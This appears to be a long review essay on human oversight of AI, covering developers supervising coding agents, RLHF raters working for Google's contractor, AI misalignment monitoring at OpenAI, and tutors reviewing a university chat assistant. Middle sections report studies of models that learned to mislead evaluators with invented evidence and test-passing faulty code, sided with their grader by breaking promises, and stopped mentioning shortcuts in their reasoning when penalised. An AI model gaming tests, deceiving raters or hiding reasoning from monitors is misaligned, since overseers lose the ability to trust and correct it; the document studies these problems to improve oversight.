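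The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. They discussed its plans with it, asking, for example, why it proposed two classes (units of code) instead of one. Some wrote the hardest code themselves and gave it to the agent as a starting point. This looks more like the operator control that Wall and colleagues studied in factories than a baggage screener's work, because the developers tried to prevent mistakes as well as catch them.

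The programmers rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps partly because they gave it small tasks, which it finished quickly. They spent more effort reviewing the results, and their standards varied with the project. One developer who worked on a large shared system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design did not matter.

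To save time, many of the developers used substitutes for reading the code:

- They judged the work by the plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

The last of these is the most worrying, because it means programmers check least in the areas they know least about. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

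Tests can be a good substitute for reading the code if they are thorough. One developer argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then ignore the code. But someone still has to notice what the tests leave out, and agents often write tests too. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work rather than laziness. Their study does not measure how many errors programmers miss with each one.

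Anthropic has good evidence that people review commands badly, and there is much less evidence that they review finished code well. Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that developers struggle with code review too. 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with what agents produce, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, of whom 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code.

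Auto mode may make this harder. If developers complete 25% more pull requests and spend the same total time reviewing them, they spend 20% less time on each. Developers could use the time they once spent answering prompts to read code, but employers might prefer that they use it to produce more.

Code review has one advantage over command approval because developers can often deal with a mistake in code later. They can come back to a confusing change, ask a colleague about it, or undo it. A permission prompt interrupts other work, and the developer has to predict what the action will do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines have changed, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but it could also be that careful people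 both read diffs and think before approving.

### Experienced users interrupt more often

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) suggests that many Claude Code users had stopped approving individual actions before the company introduced auto mode. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

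Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users, where a turn is the work between a user's request and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

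This is a reasonable interpretation, though the figures don't show that experienced users supervise better. A user who turns off prompts has to interrupt the agent to stop an action, so some of the increase may be objections that the user would otherwise have made by rejecting an action at a prompt. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it.

Most interruptions do not seem to be about safety. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 of them. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

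Watching a coding agent and interrupting it when necessary is a sensible use of human attention, because people can judge better than a classifier whether the agent is doing what they want. It offers less protection against a single destructive command, which can finish before anyone stops it. Interrupting the agent afterwards does not undo the command, so programmers who supervise this way also need either a separate check on destructive commands or a way to reverse them.

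The agent can also stop by itself. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These stops help only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, and Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

### Oversight that builders must design

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, argues that users can't oversee agents well unless builders design for it. Samir Passi also worked on the interview study with Dhanorkar, so the two works are not fully independent.

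Passi and Singh say that to oversee a system effectively, users need to know what it can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Builders tend to concentrate on intervention, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. But users who can't tell when to intervene get little use from a pause button, and they risk becoming what Passi and Singh call "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had no practical way to prevent.

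A case from the primer shows why checking the result may not be enough. Researchers at a computational biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly was close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers found the problem only when they looked at how the agent had produced the answer.

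Reading everything an agent did is not practical either. In another example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages (7,230 words) to answer one geography question. Passi and Singh therefore want builders to show selected information at useful moments, for instance by letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want deliberate friction, meaning points where the user can inspect, question or stop the work before a small error grows. Employers should provide time, training and the authority to halt an agent.

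Passi and Singh's proposals are plausible, but their fieldwork does not test whether they help people catch more errors. Passi and Singh also do not specify how much friction is right, and Anthropic's data suggest that people will switch friction off if there is too much. Auto mode is consistent with part of their argument, since it no longer relies on a prompt that many users ignored. It helps less with observation, because users who no longer see each command may learn less about what the agent does. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited agents' actions.

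Simon Willison, an independent software developer, would put more weight on limiting what an agent can access. In an August 2026 blog post, he accepted that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but noted that the classifier had missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent evidence. An agent without access to customer data can't leak it, whether or not anyone is paying attention. Anthropic acknowledges that any probabilistic defence will miss something, and treats limits on access as a second line of protection. These limits make agents less convenient to use, because each new task may need new permissions.

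For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Its documentation also suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. This advice depends on people reviewing such actions much better than the testers did, who caught only about 17% even early in a session. A developer who deliberately switches to manual approval before changing a live database may well do better, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

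According to Anthropic, users can write rules that make Claude Code ask before particular kinds of action, even in auto mode. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, four of which affect the live system, and one of those four is dangerous. A user who has to approve every action must spot the dangerous one among 200 prompts. A rule covering the live system reduces the prompts to four, which the user has time to read. Auto mode's classifier still has to catch any dangerous action that the rule does not cover.

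## Raters and reviewers in the training of AI models

People who rate a model's answers during training can change how it answers everyone, while a programmer who rejects a coding agent's command affects only one session. Companies hire thousands of contract workers to rate answers, and training on these ratings is the most direct way an AI system adapts to human judgment.

### How ratings train a model

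The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score.
3. The AI model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the AI model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

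A common formula links the scores to the choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts a 50:50 split. If one answer scores two points higher, the formula predicts that 88% of people will choose that answer. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

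Nobody reads most of the answers in the third step, so the raters' habits affect many more answers than the raters saw. Suppose the bank from the earlier sections trains its model this way. In some pairs, a clumsy letter refunds the right fee and a polished letter refunds the wrong one. Raters who notice the mistake choose the clumsy letter, and the rest choose the polished one. If 60% notice, the correct letter gets the higher score, but if only 40% notice, the wrong letter does, and training favours letters like it. The same drop in attention would let through 50% more bad letters if someone were checking them one at a time, but in training it can reverse what the model learns.

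A letter that is both polished and correct would still score best. Careless ratings therefore probably do the most damage on tasks too hard for the model, where it can't find the right answer but can make a wrong one look better.

### The raters behind Google's AI

Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former raters of Google's AI for a September 2025 article in The Guardian, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. The raters worked for GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. GlobalLogic had started in 2023 with 25 "super raters", many of them teachers and writers, and expanded the group to almost 2,000. After layoffs in 2025, about 1,500 raters of all kinds remained. Google also uses other contractors, and one organiser estimated that there were up to 12,000 workers across seven to ten companies (The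 Nation, 2025).

One rater said that in a typical task she saw a question and two answers, chose the answer that better followed the guidelines, and marked any violations. She also had to judge whether the answers were true and cited accurate sources.

Another rater's time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15 within about six months, although each answer was around 500 words long and she had to check its facts. Reading two such answers at 250 words a minute takes four minutes, which leaves 26 minutes for checking under the old limit and 11 under the new one, a cut of 58%. A third rater had ten minutes per task and dozens of tasks a day. Raters had complained about this kind of machine pacing before. In 2023 a worker at another contractor, Appen, wrote to the US Congress that the pace would make Google's chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous".

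Some raters also lacked the knowledge to judge what they saw. In December 2024 Google told contractors that raters could no longer skip questions outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One rater received questions on astrophysics and mathematics despite having "no knowledge" of either. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who entered information as well as rating answers, had to fill in chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. Managers had first told her to put quality ahead of quantity, but two months later a supervisor asked her to "just get the numbers done".

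A rater's note such as "I can't judge the physics" could be useful if someone acts on it. If the reward model receives only the rating, it can't distinguish an answer that a physicist checked from one that a writer merely found well written.

GlobalLogic had several people rate the same answer and held meetings when they disagreed. One worker said that the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their rating. Suppose two raters each judge 80% of answers correctly, independently of each other, and each answer is either good or bad. They will agree on 68% of answers and be right about 94% of those. If they settled the rest by discussing the evidence, the second rater would make the ratings much more accurate. But if the more forceful rater wins every argument, and is right no more often than the other, the final ratings are still only 80% correct, even though the two raters are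 recorded as agreeing on every answer.

Raters also had little control over the standards they applied. Guidelines sometimes changed too quickly to follow consistently. In April 2025, new guidelines allowed a model to repeat a user's racial slur but not to introduce one itself. Google told Bansal that its hate speech policies had not changed. A rater who worked on five projects said the workers had no idea how anyone used their ratings. Even if the ratings changed the model, the raters couldn't see the result, so the feedback loop was not closed.

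### Google's reply, and the dispute over pay

Google told Bansal that suppliers employ the raters. It said the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". GlobalLogic declined to comment.

If Google is right, these raters check the models more than they train them. Their ratings could still affect the models indirectly, since a company that compares two versions using human ratings will tend to release the one raters preferred. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data among the training data, but it could come from other people. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how raters work than of how much any model learned from them. Ten people are also a small sample, and workers with grievances may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

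Some of the grievances became open disputes. Bansal's interviewees reported starting wages of $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for super raters. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* repeats a report that the first super raters had earned $28 to $32, while later recruits hired through other contractors received $18 to $22. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) covered a complaint that GlobalLogic had restricted staff discussions after a team leader circulated a union's survey on pay and conditions. AFP (2025) reported that GlobalLogic fired almost 250 people that September, after several had complained about pay differences, though the timing does not prove that the complaints caused the dismissals.

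Job security matters for the quality of ratings as well as for the raters. People who fear losing their jobs have less reason to report that fifteen minutes is too short, and the company that buys the ratings may never find out. Outlook Business relayed allegations that raters were training an automatic system that could replace them, which would be another reason to feel insecure. AFP reports that an association of data labellers in Kenya wants a code of conduct with employment contracts, fair pay and a right to take breaks.

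### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Mitchell and colleagues described a loop in which training favours whatever tired people approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had already shown something similar in an experiment testing whether a model's answers became harder for people to judge after ordinary RLHF training.

The experiments used two small open models, one for each task. The first model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other model wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They could write tests and run the code. In both tasks people earned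 more for correct verdicts, and they did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. They trained one on earlier ratings of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for those. A pilot study had found that people usually judged a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. The results of these tests matched people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other.

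| | Questions, ratings of similar arguments | Questions, Chatbot Arena ratings | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in the share of answers people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

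The models hardly became more accurate, but evaluators approved more of the models' work because the mistakes had become harder to see. In the first column, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The decline wasn't due to lack of effort, since people used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs. The question-answering model had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more believable evidence. The other model wrote tangled programs that still passed the tests people were likely to try. In one example, a program passed all the evaluators' tests but failed almost three-quarters of the full set. An earlier version passed more than half of the full set, but its errors were easier to catch because the code was clearer.

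The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or more than 3,500 words, so few people could have read one within the three-minute limit. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about hurried reviewers. But giving raters more time might not be enough. People with no time limit rated similar arguments, and the reward model trained on their ratings led to answers at least as misleading as those from the model trained on Chatbot Arena data.

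When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct answers, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The problem was the gap between what earned a reward and what was true, rather than reinforcement learning itself. Today's models are much more capable than the two in this experiment, so the error rates may no longer apply, but developers still can't assume that rising approval means better answers. Checking a few answers by hand may not show whether they have improved, because developers can be fooled too.

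### Models that side with their grader

Developers now do much of their training with automatic graders, such as tests that a program must pass. A model can learn to produce what a grader rewards without any representation of the grader. It can also learn to work out what the grader will reward and act on that, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

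Reward-seeking is hard to detect because good graders reward what developers want. A model trying to please its grader will then produce the same code as one trying to write working software. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader.

They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. For the other copy, the two preferences were the other way round. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The difference between the copies measures how far the model sides with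 the grader:

gap = promises broken when the grader rewards finishing − promises broken when it rewards honesty

The researchers applied this to checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
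| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. The copy taught that the grader rewarded honesty broke its promise only 9% of the time, even though it had also been taught that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. Someone who tested this copy in the same way and saw only its behaviour might have concluded that it was honest.

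Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations that involved harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents instead described conflicting preferences between users and the leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

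As a check, the researchers trained models to please a known authority, and the method identified the right one. But the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and the researchers could not rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one side. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model would normally get. The graders were automatic, so the study does not show that models form similar beliefs about human raters.

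Another study suggests that reinforcement learning may matter less for some models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traces most of the safety-relevant traits studied in Gemini to earlier stages of training, when the model learns from large amounts of text and then from example answers. That would give more influence to the people who write or choose the examples and less to those who compare answers later. The finding would not rule out reward-seeking in a model trained with much more reinforcement learning.

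### When a penalty teaches silence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers can read it for signs of a shortcut, such as changing a test so that a faulty program passes, and may be tempted to penalise the model whenever such signs appear. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally did so.

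Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not produce a released model. During training, the model mentioned shortcuts 61% less often in its reasoning, as measured by the frequency of associated words, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

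Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and that the 26% increase applies to actual shortcuts:

| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The problem was getting worse, but a reviewer could have discovered this only by checking the solutions. A search of the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement, and a count of the shortcuts mentioned there would have shown a small one.

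In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model learned what earned a high score. There were only two runs, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a larger model.

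The model in this run adapted to oversight by hiding the evidence that overseers needed. A hospital that fined nurses for every mistake they reported would probably get fewer reports, and its managers might think that care had improved. Dragan and Popa give this run as an example of why Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This complicates the case for closed loops. Factory operators who saw why a machine kept jamming could remove the cause. A developer who reads about a shortcut in a model's reasoning can likewise repair the test that allowed it, and the reasoning remains useful evidence. If the developer instead penalises the model for mentioning the shortcut, the next shortcut may be harder to find. The drawback of Google's policy is that repairing tests is slower, and some bad reasoning may have no obvious cause to repair.

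### How flagged transcripts reach people

AI companies also monitor models that their own staff use, and software usually reads the transcripts first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response. The first uses probes to look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. The others are an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

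Filtering on this scale greatly changes what human reviewers see. Suppose a company has a million transcripts, 100 of which contain serious misbehaviour. It runs them through four filters in a row, each of which passes on 90% of the bad transcripts it receives and 10% of the harmless ones, and the filters' mistakes are independent. Reviewers would receive about 166 transcripts, 66 of them bad. Reading them at half an hour each would take 83 hours. Bad cases would make up 40% of the queue instead of 0.01%, so the prevalence effect and approval fatigue should be much less of a problem than they are for baggage screeners or programmers.

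But the other 34 bad transcripts would never reach a person, no matter how carefully people read the rest. A random audit would probably miss them too, since a sample of 1,000 rejected transcripts would have only about a 3% chance of including any. The company therefore needs something like seeded errors. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic.

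Users' reactions can help in choosing which conversations to inspect more closely. In a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, researchers describe AI judges that look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. Those conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for how its models should behave. The judges found some problems that users complained about openly, some that showed only in a change of tone, and some that users did not seem to notice.

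A twofold difference makes a search more efficient, but the search would still miss many violations. If moods worsened in a tenth of conversations, those would contain only 18% of the violations. The rest would be in conversations where the user sounded content, possibly because a wrong answer had convinced them. OpenAI is wise not to train models to improve users' moods, because if a model learned to keep people cheerful, their moods would be less useful for finding violations.

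Findings can lead to public reports or to changes in how a company uses its models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misaligned behaviour, along with six reports covering the previous six months. OpenAI also withdrew a model from internal use to test it further. One employee, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, called it a "well loved system" and said that taking it down had slowed internal work. At least in this case, the company put a finding ahead of its own convenience. GlobalLogic's raters do not describe having similar authority over how models are used.

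Mowshowitz welcomed the decision but objected to patching one problem after another, which he compared to sitting on a time bomb. Such patching could fail because, as Højmark and colleagues warn, training against a particular kind of misbehaviour may teach a model only what graders reward in that situation, without changing what it does elsewhere. One precaution would be to keep some of the findings out of training and use them only as tests, so that a model can't pass just by having learned those cases.

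## Tutors overseeing an AI learning assistant for a semester

In a study from October 2026, Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors at a German university for three months to find out what oversight is like as part of an ordinary job. The tutors had more freedom and much less time pressure than Google's raters, but they too could rarely tell whether their comments changed anything.

The tutors held weekly classes and marked exercises for a statistics course for computer science students. The course had introduced a chat assistant that discussed exercises with its 159 students. Each tutor now also had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. A tutor might write that a hint gave away too much of the solution.

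The tutors were "on the loop" in Baum and Laux's terms, because students had their answers long before a tutor read them. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. If each was a separate conversation and no two tutors read the same one, eight tutors each reading five a week for twelve weeks would have read 480, or about a fifth.

The lecturer wanted to find out how good the tutors' comments were, and how they might change the assistant's behaviour, before feeding them back into it. As a result, the assistant was changed only once, in week 9.

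### How the researchers followed the work

One of the researchers sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings with the teaching assistants and took notes without joining the discussion. The tutors attended a one-hour workshop after six weeks and another after twelve. At each one, they wrote down their experiences individually, then sorted them into themes in groups of four. They also filled in four questionnaires over the semester, the first before they knew about the oversight task. None of the researchers belonged to the team that ran the course, which probably made it easier for the tutors to complain.

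This was action research, in which researchers try to improve a situation while they study it. After the first workshop, Faas and colleagues redesigned the tutors' interface to address the problems they had heard about, then observed what happened.

### Five features of good oversight work

The redesign followed a model of good oversight work with two origins, one of which was general research on jobs. Parker and Knight (2024), in *The SMART model of work design*, grouped the features of a good job into five categories: stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. Their surveys of 1,107 and 709 people supported this grouping. Among 573 people surveyed three times, each category predicted later job satisfaction, either directly or through an intermediate factor such as finding the work meaningful.

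The other origin was the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Twelve people from psychology and computer science, all with grading experience, met in groups of three to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each.

Most tutors started by regrading every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits. On reflection, they preferred to focus on certain cases, such as answers with full marks or none, or students who had narrowly failed.

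In a second session, the groups designed their own interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests so that overseers would not feel they had to grade each one. One of the two also added a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange or funny answers with other overseers.

The researchers concluded that overseers need to understand their own role, understand the AI, contribute something meaningful and have contact with others. These needs overlapped with Parker and Knight's categories, so the researchers combined the two into twelve points for designers to consider. The table summarises these points and what the tutors said in their first workshop.

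| Feature | What it means for oversight | What the tutors said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stimulating | Varied skills and a meaningful contribution | Repetitive, with occasional meaningful moments |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI and one's own role, and getting feedback | The goal was unclear and the effect invisible |
| Autonomous | Choosing when and how to do the work | Plenty of freedom |
| Relational | Contact with other overseers and the people affected, and a suitable relationship with the AI | Little connection with students |
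| Tolerable | A manageable load, and no confusion between the overseer's job and the AI's | Manageable, but perhaps not worth the effort |

Some people in the earlier workshops wanted to talk to the AI like a colleague, and one group made it look like a penguin that danced when a student's answer was good. The researchers warned that this could lead to bias and over-reliance. The tutors did not ask for anything similar, and the redesign did not encourage it.

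Faas and colleagues sorted the tutors' comments into the same five categories. Their study can therefore suggest which features mattered most to these tutors, but it is a weak test of whether the five categories are the right ones.

### Free to choose, but bored

The tutors could decide what to look for, and some developed their own guidelines. Most found the workload manageable, even though some conversations were long. But they also called the work "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore", and mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings. One tutor said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

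The tutors found some parts of the work rewarding. One described correcting the assistant's misbehaviour as "a dopamine hit", and another said the conversations made them reflect on how to help students. Others enjoyed learning from the students' prompts. Faas and colleagues point out that if oversight is made more instructive, overseers who learn from the system they are checking may become less able to judge it independently. Baum and Laux had the same concern about clinicians who absorb a warning system's assessments of their patients.

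The tutors' biggest complaint in the first workshop, raised by seven of the eight, was that they could not tell whether their comments had any effect. People usually feel more competent as they practise a task, but between weeks 5 and 9 only one tutor's rating of mastery rose, and some tutors reported less mastery. Like the tutors, self-regulating mining groups chose their own methods, but the miners could see how much progress they had made in mining the coal.

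The tutors were also unsure what they were supposed to achieve. They found it hard to balance their judgments, and some felt they were only giving an opinion. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another.

### Six changes in week 9

The researchers introduced six changes together, which left about three weeks to observe their effects.

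| Change | What it did | How it worked out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by features such as length | Tutors valued the control and found the work more interesting |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation, with a comment, for the others to discuss | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | It was useful, but too infrequent |
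| Save for later | Let tutors put a conversation aside | Tutors said little about it, but one used it to discuss cases in person |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student about a mistake or misunderstanding | It did little for connection, since students couldn't reply, but some tutors liked intervening directly |
| Revised instructions | Changed the assistant's behaviour in line with recurring themes in the tutors' comments | Tutors valued the change but wanted it to happen continuously |

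The revised instructions mainly told the assistant to explain context briefly and give less revealing hints. After this change, the tutors had a clearer idea of why the work might matter. They described its purpose as improving the assistant for future students.

Tutors worked around gaps in the interface both before and after its redesign. Before the sharing page existed, they passed anonymised conversations to each other through private channels. After the redesign, one tutor used the student messaging feature to comment on individual mistakes by the assistant, because the official form covered only whole conversations. Workarounds like these can show an employer what the system lacks. The private sharing also put students' privacy at risk, and a sharing page inside the system makes that risk easier to control.

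The conversation filter was one of the two most popular changes, but it could make oversight less reliable. If the assistant gives its worst answers in short, routine conversations, tutors who filter for long and interesting ones will not see them. A university could address this by assigning, say, two of the five weekly conversations at random and letting tutors choose the other three. The earlier workshops had a similar problem. One participant felt bad about lowering students' marks, and another was happier looking for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, but an overseer who checks only for harsh marking will miss marks that are too generous.

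### Ratings that did not match the discussions

The questionnaire results were less consistent than those of the second workshop. After the changes, ratings of mastery rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for one. But all except one rated the work as equally or less connected to other people than before, even though they had praised the sharing page. Ratings of how tolerable the work was also fell somewhat. Ratings of stimulation became more varied, so the changes may have helped some tutors and not others.

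Faas and colleagues suggest that the sharing page made tutors notice how little contact the task otherwise offered. They also note that the tutors were students themselves and had more to do towards the end of the semester, which could explain why the work seemed less tolerable.

The wording of the questions may also explain some of the results. Only two questions measured connection. One asked whether the work was likely to affect other people's lives significantly, and the other asked whether it gave tutors a chance to get to know others. The tutors already met every week, so a page for sharing conversations might not change either answer.

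Similarly, the questions on stimulation covered thinking, varied skills and problems without an obvious answer, but not boredom. How much a hint should reveal is a problem without an obvious answer, even for a tutor who has judged it many times. This may be why oversight and tutoring scored about the same on stimulation, although tutors found oversight much duller.

The rise in mastery is encouraging, but some of it may show only that the tutors had noticed the new inbox. One of the three mastery questions asked whether tutors received feedback on their performance from others, which the inbox provided. With only eight people, the researchers did not test any of these differences statistically.

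### Why a better interface was not enough

In the second workshop, all eight tutors were still concerned about whether their feedback made a difference. Faas and colleagues concluded that a better interface cannot compensate for the lack of a closed feedback loop. The tutors' comments had changed the assistant only once, so for most of the semester an interface would have had no effect to show. On this view, the tutors' uncertainty came from how the university had organised oversight.

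This argument is convincing, but the study does not test it directly. No group of tutors had a continuously closed loop, so nobody knows how much better they would have felt with one. The revised instructions and the feedback inbox also arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate.

Even when a feedback loop exists, the interface affects whether overseers can see their influence. At least one tutor noticed the change in the assistant's behaviour, but another said the effect of their work was "not always so visible". Suppose the bank from the earlier sections changes its model's instructions after reviewers reject 30 letters about overdraft fees. If the bank doesn't tell the reviewers, they may think it ignored them. A short note linking the new instruction to their rejections would show them their effect and take little effort to write.

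The tutors also lacked a shared standard. If half of them want the assistant to give fuller hints and half want it to reveal less, feeding every comment back will not produce a better assistant. Faas and colleagues argue that choosing the standard is a decision about values, which somebody has to make and take responsibility for. An interface can display the standard and show tutors where they disagree, but people have to decide how much help a student should get. If the teaching team doesn't decide, whichever tutor reads the conversation will.

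The lecturer's caution was therefore reasonable. Immediate updates would have exposed 159 students to changes based on contradictory comments. But waiting left the tutors doubting that their work was worthwhile. Revising the instructions every few weeks, after the tutors and the teaching team had agreed on what they wanted, might have been a better compromise.

### Does good work lead to better detection?

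Faas and colleagues followed only eight people on one course, without a control group, and did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. The study is good evidence of what these tutors found frustrating, but it can't show that happier tutors are better overseers.

Research on jobs in general offers only indirect support. In a sample of 108 employees, Parker and Knight found that scores on some of their five categories were related to leaders' ratings of the employees' performance. Those ratings cover much more than noticing errors, and the relationship may also arise because good employees get better jobs.

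An experiment on overseeing drones provides somewhat closer evidence. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people watch videos of a drone that ran into problems such as strong wind or a low battery. They had seven seconds to choose an action that would prevent a crash, and an AI left them one, two, four or all six of the possible actions. People with only one option made the most accurate decisions, because the AI never removed the right action, but they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful. These differences grew over about ten minutes of work. In the later version, *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), the researchers call it surprising that only the restriction to a single action improved performance.

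Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous made more accurate decisions, by about five percentage points for each extra point on a seven-point scale. But people learned after every decision whether they had saved the drone, so doing well may have made them feel more autonomous. People who found the task more meaningful or motivating took longer to decide but were no more accurate. The experiment did not test whether people notice a bad recommendation.

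In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) studied something closer to the tutors' doubts about their impact. They hired 2,471 online workers, who did not know they were in an experiment, to mark cells in medical images. They told one group that it was helping researchers identify tumour cells, gave a second group no explanation, and told a third that its work would be discarded.

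The share of cells marked accurately was about 7 percentage points lower in the third group than in the second. Workers who believed they were helping cancer research marked more images, but not reliably more accurately. The third group's lower accuracy suggests that people can be careless when their work is pointless. A simpler explanation is that, as Chandler and Kapelner note, people have no incentive to be careful if nobody will check the result. The third group did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than the second group did, which also points towards incentives, though only people who finished the task answered that question. Accuracy meant clicking within two pixels of a cell's centre, so it reflects careful clicking as well as detection.

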